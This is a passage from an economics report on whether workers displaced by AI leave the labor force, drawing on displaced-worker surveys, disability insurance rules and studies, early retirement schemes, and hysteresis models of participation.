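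The survey has no comparison group, so it is hard to tell how many of the leavers would have left anyway. As a rough comparison, the 72.9 percent of prime-age displaced workers who were working is about 8 points below the 80.7 percent of all prime-age Americans who had a job in November 2026. The true effect of the job loss is probably larger than 8 points, because the national figure includes people who have rarely or never worked, while every long-tenured displaced worker had held one job for at least three years.

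Workers whose employers abolished their positions may be the best guide to AI displacement, because an employer that replaces a claims analyst with software will usually abolish her position and keep the office open. These workers are more likely than the average displaced worker to be out of the labor force. In January 2024, 22.6 percent of long-tenured workers who had lost their jobs this way were out of the labor force, compared with 15.0 percent of those whose plant or company had closed or moved. Abolished positions accounted for 44.4 percent of long-tenured job losses in 2023–25, up from 37.5 percent in 2021–23. If 22.6 percent of workers displaced by AI left the labor force, AI would have to displace about 12 million workers to lower participation by one percentage point, compared with 17.6 million on the same assumptions at the 15.7 percent average. But employers abolish positions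 for many reasons besides AI, and the workers who lose them are slightly older than other displaced workers.

Among people who lost a full-time job and had found another by January 2026, about 49 percent were earning at least as much as before, down from 62 percent in January 2024. The share working again hardly changed over that period. This pattern is consistent with a weaker job market in which people accept lower pay instead of giving up on work.

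In a severe recession, far fewer people who lose their jobs find work. Only 49 percent of long-tenured workers who lost jobs in 2007–09 were working in January 2010, according to figures that Davis and von Wachter cite. Of those working, 36 percent earned at least 20 percent less than in their old job.

### Workers whose occupations technology shrank

Most people in these studies lost their jobs for reasons unrelated to technology. Mei and Rindels, economists at Goldman Sachs, tried to isolate those who lost jobs because of it. According to Lichtenberg's *Goldman just looked at 40 years of data on the ‘scarring’ effects* (2026), they identified the occupations in which technology had reduced employment most in each decade since 1980. They then used long-running national surveys to follow more than 20,000 people, some born in the 1950s and 1960s and others in the 1980s, and examined what happened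 to those who lost jobs in these occupations.

Workers who lost jobs in occupations that technology was shrinking took about a month longer to find a new job than other displaced workers, and their real pay fell by over 3 percentage points more when they did. Over the next ten years, their real earnings grew by nearly 10 points less than those of people who had never lost a job, and by 5 points less than those of other displaced workers. So about half of the nearly 10-point gap is associated with losing any job, and the rest with losing one in a shrinking occupation.

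Mei and Rindels attribute much of the damage to what they call occupational downgrading. Displaced workers tended to move into more routine jobs that required less analysis and less dealing with people, because the technology that had cut their old jobs had also lowered the value of their skills. This suggests that changing occupation is costly when a worker's skills lose value. The Pennsylvania economists could not test this because their records did not include occupations.

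Younger, college-educated and urban workers lost about half as much over the decade as other workers displaced by technology. They changed occupations more readily and more often moved into work that required more analysis. Mei and Rindels take this as evidence against the view that AI will hurt new graduates most. But they studied earlier technologies, which mostly replaced routine work. Young people could then move into analytical jobs, but AI systems can now do a good deal of analytical work too.

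The study found that workers displaced by technology already fared worse than other displaced workers, and that the gap widened in a recession. Its main finding about leaving the labor force is that the gap in that risk grew by about 5 percentage points. The gap in the risk of becoming unemployed again also grew by 5 points, and the gap in time unemployed grew by about three weeks. Wallace's *Losing your job to AI doesn’t just lead to unemployment* describes the same result as a 5-point rise in the likelihood of "subsequent joblessness," which could cover both risks.

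Lichtenberg gives no figure for how often these workers left the labor force in ordinary times, so the 5 points could be a large increase or a modest one. The national effect would be small either way. If AI displaced 6.5 percent of workers during a recession, and this caused 5 percent of them to leave the labor force, participation would fall by 0.065 × 0.05 × 61.8 = 0.2 points. Some of those people would later return. The study is also not a good guide to early retirement, because the younger group is still in its late thirties and forties, and most of the older group's careers since 1980 came before normal retirement age.

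Retraining reduced the losses a little. People who took a vocational or technical course within three years of losing a job saw their wages grow about 2 percentage points more over the following decade, roughly a fifth of the gap between workers displaced by technology and people who had never lost a job. They were also 10 percentage points less likely to become unemployed again. Wallace quotes Mei and Rindels as saying that retrained workers tended to move into jobs requiring advanced skills, which made them less vulnerable to later automation.

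These comparisons probably overstate the effect of training. People who sign up for a course within three years of a layoff are likely to be more determined to work than people who do not, and some would have done better than the others even without the course. The lower risk of unemployment is also weak evidence about participation, because a person can avoid unemployment by working or by no longer looking for work.

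### Why lower earnings are weak evidence of exit

Suppose 100 people in each of two towns lose jobs that paid $4,000 a month. In Ashford, all of them find new jobs at $3,000. In Benton, 75 find new jobs at $4,000 and 25 stop working for good. Average earnings fall by 25 percent in both groups, counting people without jobs as earning zero, but only in Benton have people left the labor force.

The median worker loses 25 percent in Ashford and nothing in Benton. In the Social Security records that Davis and von Wachter used, the median worker's loss was about as large as the average loss and lasted longer. Surveys also show that most people who lose jobs go back to work. Davis and von Wachter concluded that most of the loss came from lower hourly pay or shorter hours, so the typical displaced worker is more like the people in Ashford.

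The 25 percent earnings loss that Jacobson and colleagues found covers only people who kept working, because their sample required some wages in Pennsylvania in every calendar year. It therefore doesn't show how many people left the labor force. They reported that about 20 percent of long-serving workers who left their employers never earned a wage in the state again, many because they had retired, moved away or started working for themselves. Jacobson and colleagues also cite research by Tannery on workers who dropped out of the state's wage records between 1979 and 1987 for reasons other than retirement, 60 percent of whom had moved to another state. If that share applied here, at most 8 percent of the long-serving workers stayed in Pennsylvania without a wage for a reason other than retirement. Some of them would have been self-employed or still looking for work, while early retirees would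 add to the number who left the labor force.

Davis and von Wachter counted people with no earnings, but their main estimates cover men who lost jobs by age 50 and were followed until 55. These estimates therefore leave out the ages at which displaced workers most often stop working.

Lower pay can still lead people to leave the labor force. Mas and Pallais estimate that the average job applicant would keep working unless pay fell by more than two-fifths. The losses of 10 to 25 percent typical of these studies would not be enough. The average loss of 38 percent among workers who left Pennsylvania manufacturing comes close, and many of them must have lost more. Those people were still working, because the sample included only workers with wages in every year. Others may have turned down similar offers and dropped out of the sample.

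A large loss of earnings can also keep people in the labor force longer. A woman who takes a 25 percent pay cut at 45 will probably save less, and may have to work until 67 instead of retiring at 62. Mei and Rindels found that people displaced between the ages of 25 and 35 were less likely to be married at any given age and built up less wealth, largely because they bought homes later. People with smaller savings and no spouse's income would find it harder to stop working.

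## Disability benefits and early retirement as ways out

Americans who stop looking for work and have no working spouse or large savings usually get their income from Social Security, which pays disability benefits to people too ill to work and retirement benefits from the age of 62. These benefits matter most for whether a fall in participation lasts, because people who take them seldom go back to work. *Job loss and disability insurance* (Bratsberg, Fevang and Røed, 2013) reports that 8,412 people in Norway were drawing a disability benefit with a four-year limit at the end of 2004, and that only 2 percent of them had returned to work three years later. Another 29 percent had moved to a permanent disability pension, and most of the rest were still on the time-limited benefit.

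The number of people who leave the labor force for good after losing work to AI depends partly on how many qualify for disability or early retirement benefits.

### How Social Security decides a disability claim

Social Security Disability Insurance covers people who have paid Social Security taxes for long enough and recently enough. A worker over 30 generally needs five years of work in the last ten. A separate program, Supplemental Security Income, uses the same medical test but requires no work history and pays only people with little money. Examiners decide a claim in five steps:

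1. They turn down anyone earning more than a set amount, which is $1,690 a month in 2026 for applicants who are not blind.
2. They turn down anyone without a severe medical condition that will last at least a year or lead to death.
3. They approve anyone whose condition appears on an official list of disabling impairments or is equally serious.
4. They turn down anyone who could still do a job they held in the past five years.
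5. They turn down anyone who could do other work that exists in significant numbers in the national economy, given their age, education and work experience. They approve everyone else.

Age makes the most difference at the fifth step. Suppose a bad back limits a 52-year-old warehouse worker to jobs done sitting down. If he finished high school but has no skills he could use at a desk, the rules normally count him as disabled. A 45-year-old with the same back problem, schooling and work history would normally lose his claim, because the rules treat someone under 50 as able to adapt to a new kind of work. The rules become still more generous at 55.

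The test is whether an applicant could do a job, not whether anyone would hire them. Pauline Thomas, the applicant in *Barnhart v. Thomas* (2003), had been an elevator operator until her employer eliminated the job. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously that Social Security could turn her down because she could still operate an elevator, without considering whether such jobs still existed in significant numbers. By the same reasoning, a bookkeeper who can still keep books would be turned down at the fourth step even if software had taken over all bookkeeping.

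Norwegian law is looser. A doctor must certify that poor health is the main reason a person cannot work, but officials may then consider the applicant's chances of finding a job.

The size of the benefit also affects who applies. In 2026 it replaces 90 percent of the first $1,286 of a worker's average monthly earnings, 32 percent of earnings from there to $7,749, and 15 percent of earnings above that, up to a cap. Someone who averaged $2,500 a month would get about $1,546, or 62 percent of their old pay. Someone who averaged $7,000 would get about $2,986, or 43 percent. After two years on the program, recipients also get Medicare, the public health insurance that other Americans receive at 65. Medicare is worth more to low earners relative to their pay.

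### Workers who claim only if they lose their jobs

Many people with health problems work but would apply for disability benefits if they lost their jobs. The economists Autor and Duggan called them "conditional applicants" in *The Rise in the Disability Rolls and the Decline in Unemployment* (2003) and modeled how their number changes.

In the model, a worker compares the value of a job, which depends on pay and health, with the value of the benefit. Workers who value their jobs least quit at once and apply. Those who value their jobs most would look for another if they lost their current one. Conditional applicants, who fall in between, keep working but would apply for the benefit if they lost their jobs.

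In Autor and Duggan's numerical illustration of the model, people quit at once if their job is worth less than 0.82 times the benefit, and they look for new work after a layoff if it is worth more than 1.16 times the benefit. These thresholds assume that an unemployed person has a 50 percent chance of finding work in each period. If that chance falls to 25 percent, the upper threshold rises to 1.51, so a worker whose job is worth 1.3 times the benefit would respond to a layoff by applying for benefits instead of looking for work. The lower threshold does not move, because people who plan to quit anyway do not care how hard it is to find another job. In the model, a bad labor market therefore adds to the disability rolls only through people who lose their jobs or cannot find new ones.

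Autor and Duggan tested whether disability insurance had changed what happened to people who lost work. The program had become easier to enter after 1984, when Congress told Social Security to give more weight to pain, mental illness and the opinions of applicants' own doctors. Benefits had also grown relative to low earners' pay, because the benefit formula rises with average wages and low earners' wages had fallen behind. For a low-paid man in his late fifties, benefits could replace 52 percent of earnings in 1979 and 74 percent in 1999. Between 1984 and 2001, the share of adults under 65 on the program rose by 60 percent.

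To measure the effect of job losses, the study predicted each state's employment change from its mix of industries and how fast those industries grew in the rest of the country. This excluded changes caused by the state's own workers deciding to leave their jobs. Before 1984, when such a shock lowered the employment rate of high school dropouts by one point, the share outside the labor force rose by 0.57 points and the share unemployed rose by 0.43 points. After 1984, the share outside the labor force rose by 0.91 points. Disability applications also became two to three times as responsive to job losses, an increase large enough to account for the change.

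One estimate is that the unemployment rate in 1998 would have been almost half a point higher if disability insurance had not changed, because more people would have kept looking for work. The same calculation implies that the changes lowered participation among adults aged 25 to 64 by about 0.35 points. It is a rough calculation based on differences between states over three-year periods, so it cannot separate people who lost a job and gave up looking from people who were already out of the labor force and found it harder to return. It also cannot separate the effect of easier screening from that of higher benefits.

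*The Impact of Economic Conditions on Participation in Disability Programs* (2002), by Black, Daniel and Sanders, found a similar pattern in Appalachian counties during the coal boom of the 1970s and the bust of the 1980s. A 10 percent fall in a county's earnings raised its disability insurance payments by 3 to 4 percent and its Supplemental Security Income payments by 4 to 7 percent. Lasting changes had a much bigger effect than brief ones, so a temporary slump is a poor guide to what would happen if AI permanently removed a town's main source of work.

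### Bankruptcies in Norway and mine closures in Britain

Workers in failing health are more likely to be laid off, so simply comparing laid-off workers with others can make job loss look like the cause of disability when poor health caused both. Bratsberg and colleagues avoided this by studying firms that went bankrupt, where everyone lost their job regardless of health. They linked court records to Norwegian employment and benefit records for 1992 to 2007 and compared full-time workers at firms that would go bankrupt within four years with those at stable firms.

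In Norway, job loss raised a man's risk of entering permanent disability within six years by 2.6 percentage points, more than doubling it. It raised a woman's risk by 1.6 points, an increase of about 50 percent. The effect was larger where other jobs were harder to find. Extrapolated to all Norwegian job losses, these estimates imply that job loss caused about 28 percent of new disability claims among men and 13 percent among women.

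The effect on participation was even larger. Four years later, men who had lost jobs were 9.0 percentage points more likely to be outside the labor force than similar men who had not, and women were 12.1 points more likely. Job loss roughly doubled the risk for both. This comparison excludes people who would have left anyway, which the American displaced worker survey cannot do. If AI displaced 6.5 percent of American workers and they responded like these Norwegians, participation would be about 0.4 points lower four years later (0.065 × 0.105 × 61.8). Levy Yeyati's 8 percent exit share implies a similar drop of 0.3 points. But Norway pays sick workers their full wage for up to a year and about two-thirds of it after that, so Americans would probably leave the labor force less often.

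Earlier Norwegian studies found effects only about a tenth as large. They identified layoffs from employment registers alone, where a firm that splits in two or merges with another looks like one that has closed. Many of the workers they counted as displaced had not lost their jobs, which pulled the estimates toward zero.

Some of these workers did become ill. Men who lost their jobs were 34 percent more likely to die within six years, although women were not. But illness cannot explain the overall growth of Norway's disability rolls. Between 1993 and 2006, the share of working-age people on health-related benefits rose from 15.2 to 20.4 percent, while the share of adults who reported good health rose slightly. Norwegian employers paid nothing toward long-term disability benefits, so a firm that wanted to cut staff could save money if a worker went on disability instead of being laid off.

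In Britain, most of the remaining deep coal mines closed in the 1980s and 1990s. The closures mainly led to a surge in the number of men claiming incapacity benefits, which go to people too ill to work, rather than a lasting rise in recorded unemployment. The first claimants were mostly former miners. As jobs stayed scarce, less healthy people who had never worked in a mine, including many women, lost out in the competition for them and began to claim too.

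In September 2023, 11.3 percent of working-age adults in the former coalfields were claiming incapacity benefits, compared with 8.1 percent in Great Britain as a whole and 5.8 percent in South East England. Unemployment in the coalfields, at 3.7 percent, was slightly below the national rate. Some of the gap in claims reflects poorer health in these areas, including damage from mining. Most of the miners who lost their jobs in the 1980s had passed pension age by 2023, so the rate of claims has stayed high even though most of them are no longer counted in it.

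### How many recipients would have worked anyway

Disability rolls grow after job losses, but this does not prove that the benefits keep people out of work. Some recipients could not have found or kept a job even if Social Security had turned them down.

Maestas, Mullen and Strand (2013), in *Does Disability Insurance Receipt Discourage Work?*, measured how much disability benefits reduce employment, using the fact that some examiners approve more claims than others. Suppose a strict examiner approves 30 of every 100 applicants and a lenient one approves 40. If both see similar people, 10 of every 100 applicants get benefits only if they draw the lenient examiner. If 2.8 more of every 100 applicants are working a few years later in the strict examiner's group than in the lenient one's, the benefits must have kept 2.8 of those 10 people, or 28 percent, out of work.

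In the United States, receiving disability benefits reduced employment by an estimated 28 percentage points among the 23 percent of applicants whose result depended on which examiner reviewed their case. If Social Security had turned down all of these borderline cases, about six more of every 100 applicants would have worked. The effect ranged from zero for people with the most severe impairments to 50 points for those with the mildest.

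*The Effect of Disability Insurance Receipt on Labor Supply* (French and Song, 2014) compares applicants whose appeals went to lenient judges with those whose appeals went to strict ones. Judges get cases more or less at random. Receiving benefits lowered labor force participation by 26 percentage points three years after the decision, and by less among older people and college graduates. This probably understates the effect of benefits, because more than 60 percent of the people a judge turned down later got them, so many people in the comparison group were also receiving benefits or still trying to get them.

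About three-quarters of borderline recipients, then, would not have been working even without benefits. But both studies cover only people who had already applied, and to qualify, applicants must earn very little during the months or years they wait for a decision. That time out of work may make it harder to get a job, even for those who are turned down. A displaced worker who would have kept searching without the program, but who applied and was turned down, counts in these studies as someone who would not have worked anyway. The studies therefore give a lower limit for how much disability insurance reduces participation. Autor and Duggan's state comparisons may be closer to the full effect.

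Whether disability benefits or the lost job kept a person out of work matters more for policy than for predicting AI's effect on participation. If a 57-year-old with heart trouble loses her job to software and never works again, participation falls either way. But the studies of applicants suggest that tightening the program would return only a minority of these people to work.

### Why the American rolls have shrunk

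Autor and Duggan predicted in 2003 that the share of adults on disability insurance would rise by another 40 percent. The number of disabled workers drawing benefits rose from 5.3 million in 2001 to about 9.0 million in 2014. Autor and Duggan (2006) also attributed part of the program's growth to a large increase in the number of women who had worked long enough to be insured. But after 2014 the number of disabled workers drawing benefits fell every year, to about 7.2 million at the end of 2024.

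Part of the fall occurred because the large generation born after the Second World War was reaching full retirement age, when disability recipients move to retirement benefits. Fewer people also applied, and judges approved a smaller share of those who appealed. This has made disability benefits a narrower way out of work than they were when Autor and Duggan studied them.

Most of these years also had low unemployment, and the one deep recession, in 2020, was short. By Autor and Duggan's reasoning, conditional applicants do not apply while they have jobs, so the rolls are a poor guide to how many people would claim benefits after a large wave of layoffs. The current rules could also change, as they did in the 1980s. Early in that decade, Social Security reviewed disability recipients and ended benefits for more than 380,000 of them during a severe recession. Seventeen states refused to cooperate,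 and Congress then passed the 1984 law that made the program easier to enter than before.

### Retiring after a late job loss

Early retirement requires no medical test. Americans can claim Social Security retirement benefits at 62, although people born in 1960 or later get a monthly benefit 30 percent smaller than if they had waited until 67. A 62-year-old claims analyst who loses her job can start collecting benefits, which raises the lowest wage she would accept for a new job. If she were 55 and stopped working, she would have to live for seven years on savings, a spouse's pay or an employer's pension.

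Even so, job loss at 55 often ends a career. In *Job Loss and Employment Patterns of Older Workers* (2001), Chan and Stevens followed Americans who had lost jobs after 50. Four years after a job loss at 55, the employment rate was still 20 percentage points below that of similar people who had not lost a job. Some of those without jobs were still looking for work, so the effect on participation was smaller, and some would work again before they retired. But a worker who is out of work from 55 to 59 has few years left to return.

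From the 1970s to the 1990s, France, Germany, Belgium and the Netherlands let people who lost or gave up their jobs in their late fifties draw a pension or a long unemployment benefit until normal retirement age. The governments did this partly to free jobs for the young. Employers used the schemes to cut staff without conflict, since the state paid much of the cost. By 2000, fewer than 40 percent of Germans and Dutch people aged 55 to 64 had a job.

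Governments then closed most of these schemes and raised pension ages. By 2023 more than 70 percent of people in this age group were working in both countries. Most of those who had retired early never went back to work. Everyone who had been 55 to 64 in 2000 was at least 78 by 2023, so the recovery came from younger people who reached their late fifties under different rules and stayed at work.

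Europeans who retired early left work permanently, but participation in their countries eventually recovered. Early retirement stayed common for a generation because governments kept the schemes open that long. A wave of early retirement caused by AI could likewise outlast the layoffs if the rules kept encouraging new groups of older workers to leave.

### What computers did to retirement

New technology can push older workers toward retirement without displacing them, if they would rather stop working than learn to use it. A 61-year-old editor with three years left to work might decide that learning to use AI is not worth the effort, but another editor of that age might use it to check grammar and facts and enjoy the job more.

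Studies cited in *Are the Careers of Older Workers Being Cut Short by AI?* (Sanzenbacher, 2026) suggest that pressure to use computers led some people to retire early (Hudomiet and Willis, 2022), while people who used computers a lot found it more attractive to keep working (Friedberg, 2003). The second result is hard to interpret, because someone who plans to work until 67 has more reason to learn a new program than someone who plans to stop at 62. Computer users may therefore have had longer careers partly because people who already planned to work longer were more likely to learn to use computers.

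Surveys suggest that older workers are less keen on AI than younger ones. In one survey reported by Sanzenbacher, 18 percent of people aged 50 to 64 used generative AI, a much lower share than of people in their thirties and forties. In another, 28 percent of workers aged 55 and over saw AI only as a threat, and 18 percent saw it only as an opportunity.

### Older workers before and after ChatGPT

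Sanzenbacher, an economist at Boston College, then tested whether older workers in jobs that AI can do have begun to leave work more often. He used the household survey, which interviews people for four months, stops for eight, and then interviews them for four more. He took people aged 55 and over who were working at their fourth interview and checked whether they were still working at their last one, a year later.

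His sample covered people first observed between January 2014 and April 2025. He excluded anyone whose second observation fell between March 2020 and December 2021, when the pandemic disrupted work. He also excluded people whose year between observations included the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022, since they belonged to neither the period before it nor the period after.

He used an AI exposure score developed at Tufts University, which rates each occupation from 0 to 100. The score combines three earlier measures. The most heavily weighted is the share of a job's tasks that workers could do at least twice as fast with language models. The others measure how well the job's tasks suit machine learning and how far AI can match the human abilities the job requires. Web designers score 100, programmers 97 and orderlies 4. The older workers he studied had an average score of 54, with a standard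 deviation of 18.

Older workers in jobs exposed to AI tend to be better paid and better educated and to have had longer careers. In the whole sample, 11.7 percent of those with above-median exposure had stopped working a year later, compared with 14.1 percent of the rest. So Sanzenbacher tested whether this gap changed after ChatGPT's release, controlling for education, pay, family and other characteristics.

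| One standard deviation more exposure went with | In general | Additional change after ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Not working a year later | −0.55 points | +0.50 points |
| Unemployed | −0.03 | +0.28 |
| Out of the labor force | −0.54 | +0.28 |
| Says they are retired | +0.11 | +0.02 |

After ChatGPT's release, workers in exposed jobs lost almost all of their former advantage. The increases in leaving work and in unemployment were statistically significant, at least at the lenient 10 percent level, but the increase in leaving the labor force was not.

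However, the estimated effects on unemployment and on leaving the labor force are the same size, 0.28 points. The second is harder to detect because older people leave the labor force for many reasons unrelated to AI. The study neither shows that AI has driven older workers out of the labor force nor rules out an effect of that size. The estimate for retirement is close to zero, so if exposed workers did leave the labor force more often, most of the extra leavers did not describe themselves as retired.

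Sanzenbacher also worked out what the results would mean for typical workers aged 55 and over in six jobs:

| Job | Stopped working within a year, before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Painters | 13.5% | 13.7% | 2% |
| Nursing and home health aides | 14.8% | 15.4% | 4% |
| Maintenance and repair workers | 12.3% | 13.4% | 9% |
| Management analysts | 10.5% | 12.2% | 16% |
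| Accountants and auditors | 9.9% | 12.1% | 22% |
| Computer programmers | 8.7% | 11.1% | 28% |

These are predictions from the exposure scores, and nobody has counted that many accountants leaving. Despite the large relative increases, accountants were less likely than painters to stop working.

The effect on national participation is small so far. The average older worker's score of 54 is three standard deviations above zero. If each standard deviation added 0.28 percentage points to the yearly chance of leaving the labor force, AI would be pushing out about 0.84 percent of the roughly 37 million employed people aged 55 and over each year. That is about 310,000 people, or 0.1 percentage points of participation. Some would come back, and the true figure could be zero. The people who became unemployed might eventually have a larger effect on participation, since Chan and Stevens found that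 job loss at this age often leads to a long absence from work.

The estimate could be too high or too low. Sanzenbacher notes that federal cuts to research spending may have hit exposed jobs especially hard, which would make AI's effect look too large, and that a boom in AI companies may be hiding some of the damage. His printed equation also has no separate term for the years after ChatGPT's release. If the full analysis has none, part of any general rise in job-leaving after 2022 would look like an effect of exposure, because his post-ChatGPT measure is zero for everyone observed earlier. He may have accounted for this another way, since his predictions are for an average economic period.

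In *Artificial Intelligence and Older Workers*, Pizzinelli and Tavares divide exposed jobs into those where AI is likely to help the worker, such as judge or lawyer, and those where it is likely to replace them, such as telemarketer or legal assistant. College graduates tend to move from the second group to the first as they age, so older graduates are safer from replacement than younger ones. But older people who lose a job stay unemployed longer and are less willing or able to change occupation, industry or city. AI might therefore displace fewer workers in their late fifties than in their twenties but cause more of them to leave the labor force.

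### Would a displaced accountant of 45 qualify?

Suppose a firm replaces a 45-year-old accountant with an AI system. If she is healthy, she cannot get disability insurance. If she has a bad back, she will probably still be denied, because accounting is done sitting down and the examiner will conclude that she can do her old job. Under *Barnhart v. Thomas*, showing that firms have stopped hiring accountants will not help her.

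She would be most likely to qualify for disability benefits with a serious mental illness, which a long spell without work could cause or worsen. She would have to show that it prevented her from doing any job that exists in significant numbers, and her age and degree would count against her. If she succeeded, she would get about $2,986 a month. French and Song found that benefits reduce work less among college graduates, which suggests that most people like her who qualify would not work much even without benefits.

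Retiring early would be no easier. She cannot draw Social Security for 17 years, and she would normally pay a 10 percent tax penalty on retirement savings withdrawn before she is 59 and a half. If she stopped working now and her health failed at 52, she would have been out of work too long to be insured for disability. Unless she has large savings or a partner who can support her, she will have to keep looking for work, even if it pays much less than $7,000.

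At 60, she would still probably fail the disability test, because she could do her old accounting job sitting down. But Social Security would be only two years away, and she could already draw on her savings without a penalty. Future benefit cuts might make retiring early less attractive, since people who expect a smaller pension have a reason to work longer. According to Sanzenbacher in *AI May Force These Workers to Retire Earlier Than Planned*, the Social Security trust fund will run out in 2032 and benefits will then fall by 22 percent unless Congress acts.

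Disability insurance is a more realistic way out for workers who already have health problems. A 48-year-old former warehouse worker with a bad back is usually turned down at the fifth step of Social Security's disability review because he could still do simple desk work, such as data entry or answering phones. AI can do much of that work. If these jobs disappeared, examiners would have less reason to turn him down, and people like him could qualify without any change in the law. How soon this happened would depend on how Social Security counts existing jobs. For decades it has relied on job descriptions that the Labor Department last updated in 1991.

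Under current rules, disability benefits and early retirement are open mainly to people over 60 and to people in poor health, especially those over 50 who did physical work. Many of the workers most exposed to AI are younger graduates in desk jobs, who would not qualify for either. Congress could loosen these rules, as it did for disability insurance in 1984. European governments have gone further and paid people in their fifties to retire. If AI displaced millions of accountants and programmers in a few years, the pressure to offer them a pension would be strong, and a pension that ended when they found work would discourage them from looking for it.

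## Hysteresis: when a temporary shock leaves a lasting mark

Hysteresis is a lasting effect of a temporary cause. People often mistake a slow recovery for a lasting decline. In Europe, participation recovered after governments closed their early retirement schemes, so the decline there was not hysteresis.

### Slow recovery and no recovery

Let p(t) be the participation rate in year *t*, and p* the rate to which the economy tends to return. The number *r*, between 0 and 1, measures how much of last year's gap carries over into this year:

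- p(t) = r × p(t − 1) + (1 − r) × p* + shock

Suppose p* is 62 percent and a single shock lowers participation to 60 percent. If *r* is 0.9, nine-tenths of the two-point gap remains after each year, so participation is 60.2 percent after one year and about 60.4 percent after two. Half the gap closes in 6.6 years (ln 0.5 / ln 0.9). If *r* is 1, the term containing p* disappears and the equation becomes p(t) = p(t − 1) + shock. Participation then stays at 60 percent until another shock moves it, because it has no normal level to return to.

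| Value of *r* | Shock remaining after 5 years | After 10 years | After 20 years | Time until half has gone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 33% | 11% | 1% | 3.1 years |
| 0.9 | 59% | 35% | 12% | 6.6 years |
| 0.95 | 77% | 60% | 36% | 13.5 years |
| 0.99 | 95% | 90% | 82% | 69 years |
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% | never |

Strictly, hysteresis means that *r* equals 1, and any lower value is persistence. If *r* were 0.99, the distinction would hardly matter to the people affected, because half the effect would still remain when their working lives ended.

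Participation can also settle at a lower rate because p* has fallen, as it does when a population ages. The rate could then end at 60 percent even with *r* at 0.5, but this would not be hysteresis.

With only a few decades of data, economists cannot easily tell these cases apart. Five years after a two-point shock, 1.5 points remain if *r* is 0.95 and 2 points if *r* is 1. An ordinary boom or recession could produce or hide that half-point difference. Estimates of *r* also tend to be too low, because over a limited period even a rate that wanders freely will sometimes cross its own average and seem to be returning to it. If *r* were 1, estimates from fifty years of annual data would average about 0.9.

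### How European unemployment gave economists the idea

The term "hysteresis" entered the debate about jobs largely through Blanchard and Summers's 1986 paper, *Hysteresis and the European Unemployment Problem*. British unemployment had never exceeded 3.3 percent between 1945 and 1970, but by 1986 it was over 12 percent. Across the Common Market countries, the rate had doubled in the 1970s and then doubled again.

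In 1985, inflation was rising slightly in Britain and West Germany despite very high unemployment. Most economists had believed that an economy has a natural unemployment rate, at which inflation is stable, and that inflation falls when unemployment is higher. But the natural rate seemed to be following the actual rate upward. One set of estimates put Britain's natural rate at 2.4 percent in the late 1960s and 9.2 percent in the early 1980s.

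Blanchard and Summers fitted an equation like the one above to about a century of unemployment data. They estimated *r* at 0.93 for Britain and 0.90 for the United States, each with a standard error of 0.04. At those values, half of a shock would remain after 9.6 years in Britain and 6.6 years in the United States, but the British estimate is within two standard errors of 1. They gave the strict definition of hysteresis in a footnote and said they would use the word more loosely, for any case where *r* was close to 1. Much of the later argument over whether hysteresis exists comes from this looser use.

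They also noticed that most of the persistence came from a few large changes in the level around which unemployment moved. American unemployment jumped in 1929 and stayed high for a decade, then dropped to a new, much lower level during the Second World War. So unemployment could stay high for years and still fall when demand for workers rose enough.

### Which mechanisms would lower participation

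Blanchard and Summers thought wage bargaining was the most promising explanation. Suppose a firm has 100 workers, who bargain for the highest wage at which the firm will keep all of them. Demand then falls unexpectedly and the firm lays off ten. The next year the remaining 90 bargain only for themselves, and choose a wage at which the firm will keep 90. Nobody bargains for the other ten, so employment stays at 90 until the next unexpected change in demand, even after demand recovers from the original fall. In the equation, *r* is 1. If laid-off workers permanently kept their say in the bargaining, employment would recover at once.

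This would mainly raise unemployment. The ten workers still want jobs at the going wage, so at first they keep looking and remain in the labor force. The explanation is also weaker for the United States, where only about one worker in ten belongs to a union.

People may also lose skills while out of work, which lowers the pay they are offered and brings it closer to their reservation wage. Employers may avoid applicants with long gaps in their work history, or older applicants who will not stay long. Blanchard and Summers pointed out that in a bad job market even able people cannot show their quality by holding a job and winning promotion. Skill loss and employers' reluctance to hire reduce participation only by first making the search less worthwhile, as does the pay cut facing the 62-year-old claims analyst. *Hysteresis in Unemployment* also discusses theories in which the long-term unemployed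 put much less downward pressure on wages than people who have just lost their jobs. If so, wages stay too high for employers to rehire the long-term unemployed.

Disability benefits and early retirement affect participation directly. Blanchard and Summers expected early retirement to lower participation, with little effect on unemployment, but were puzzled that anyone would make a permanent choice because of a temporary slump. Age is probably the reason, since a four-year slump, though temporary for the economy, takes up most of the time a 62-year-old had left to work.

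A temporary shock can also raise participation. Blanchard and Summers cite research by Clark and Summers on American women who were old enough to work during the Second World War. In 1950 more of them were in the labor force than prewar trends predicted, even though many were raising children in the baby boom. Women who had been too young to work during the war participated less than predicted. Five years after the war is too soon to show that the effect was permanent, but the comparison suggests that a few years of work can affect whether people work later.

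### The Great Recession as a test

The recession of 2007–09 was the largest American test of hysteresis since the 1930s. The participation rate fell from about 66 percent in 2007 to about 63 percent in 2014. According to *Labor Force Participation* (Aaronson, Cajner and colleagues, 2014), some economists blamed weak demand for workers, while others thought aging and other long-term changes had made the decline inevitable. By 2014 unemployment had nearly returned to its pre-recession level, but participation was still falling.

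Cajner, Coglianese and Montes (2021) report in *The Long-Lived Cyclicality of the Labor Force Participation Rate* that estimates of how much of the shortfall was due to the recession ranged from 20 to 60 percent. The lower estimates fit the historical pattern, since participation had usually moved only mildly with the business cycle. However, Van Zandweghe, of the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, found that its swings had grown larger, especially from about 1984. Erceg and Levin argued in *Labor Force Participation and Monetary Policy in the Wake of the Great Recession* that the recession caused most of the decline. In their model, participation hardly responds to small or brief shocks but drops sharply after a large and long one. If that is right, ordinary recessions would be a poor guide to how participation would respond to a large wave of AI layoffs.

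Yagan (2019), in *Employment Hysteresis from the Great Recession*, used tax records to follow people from areas that the recession hit to different degrees. For each extra percentage point by which local unemployment rose in 2007–09, working-age people from that area were over 0.3 percentage points less likely to be employed in 2015. Scaled up to the whole country, this effect accounted for more than half of the age-adjusted fall in employment between 2007 and 2015. It was larger for older people and low earners, and disability benefits replaced little of the lost income.

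The study shows that the damage outlasted the rise in unemployment, but it cannot show that the damage was permanent, because it ends in 2015, when prime-age participation was at its lowest since the early 1980s. Suppose each one-point rise in local unemployment at first lowered the employment rate by 0.8 points. With *r* at 0.85, that loss would shrink to 0.3 points in six years and to under 0.1 points by 2025. Yagan's result fits that path as well as it fits a permanent loss. Later work by Rinz, covering a wider range of ages, found smaller effects, mainly because people born between 1981 and 1996 recovered faster than others.

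### Eight years to recover

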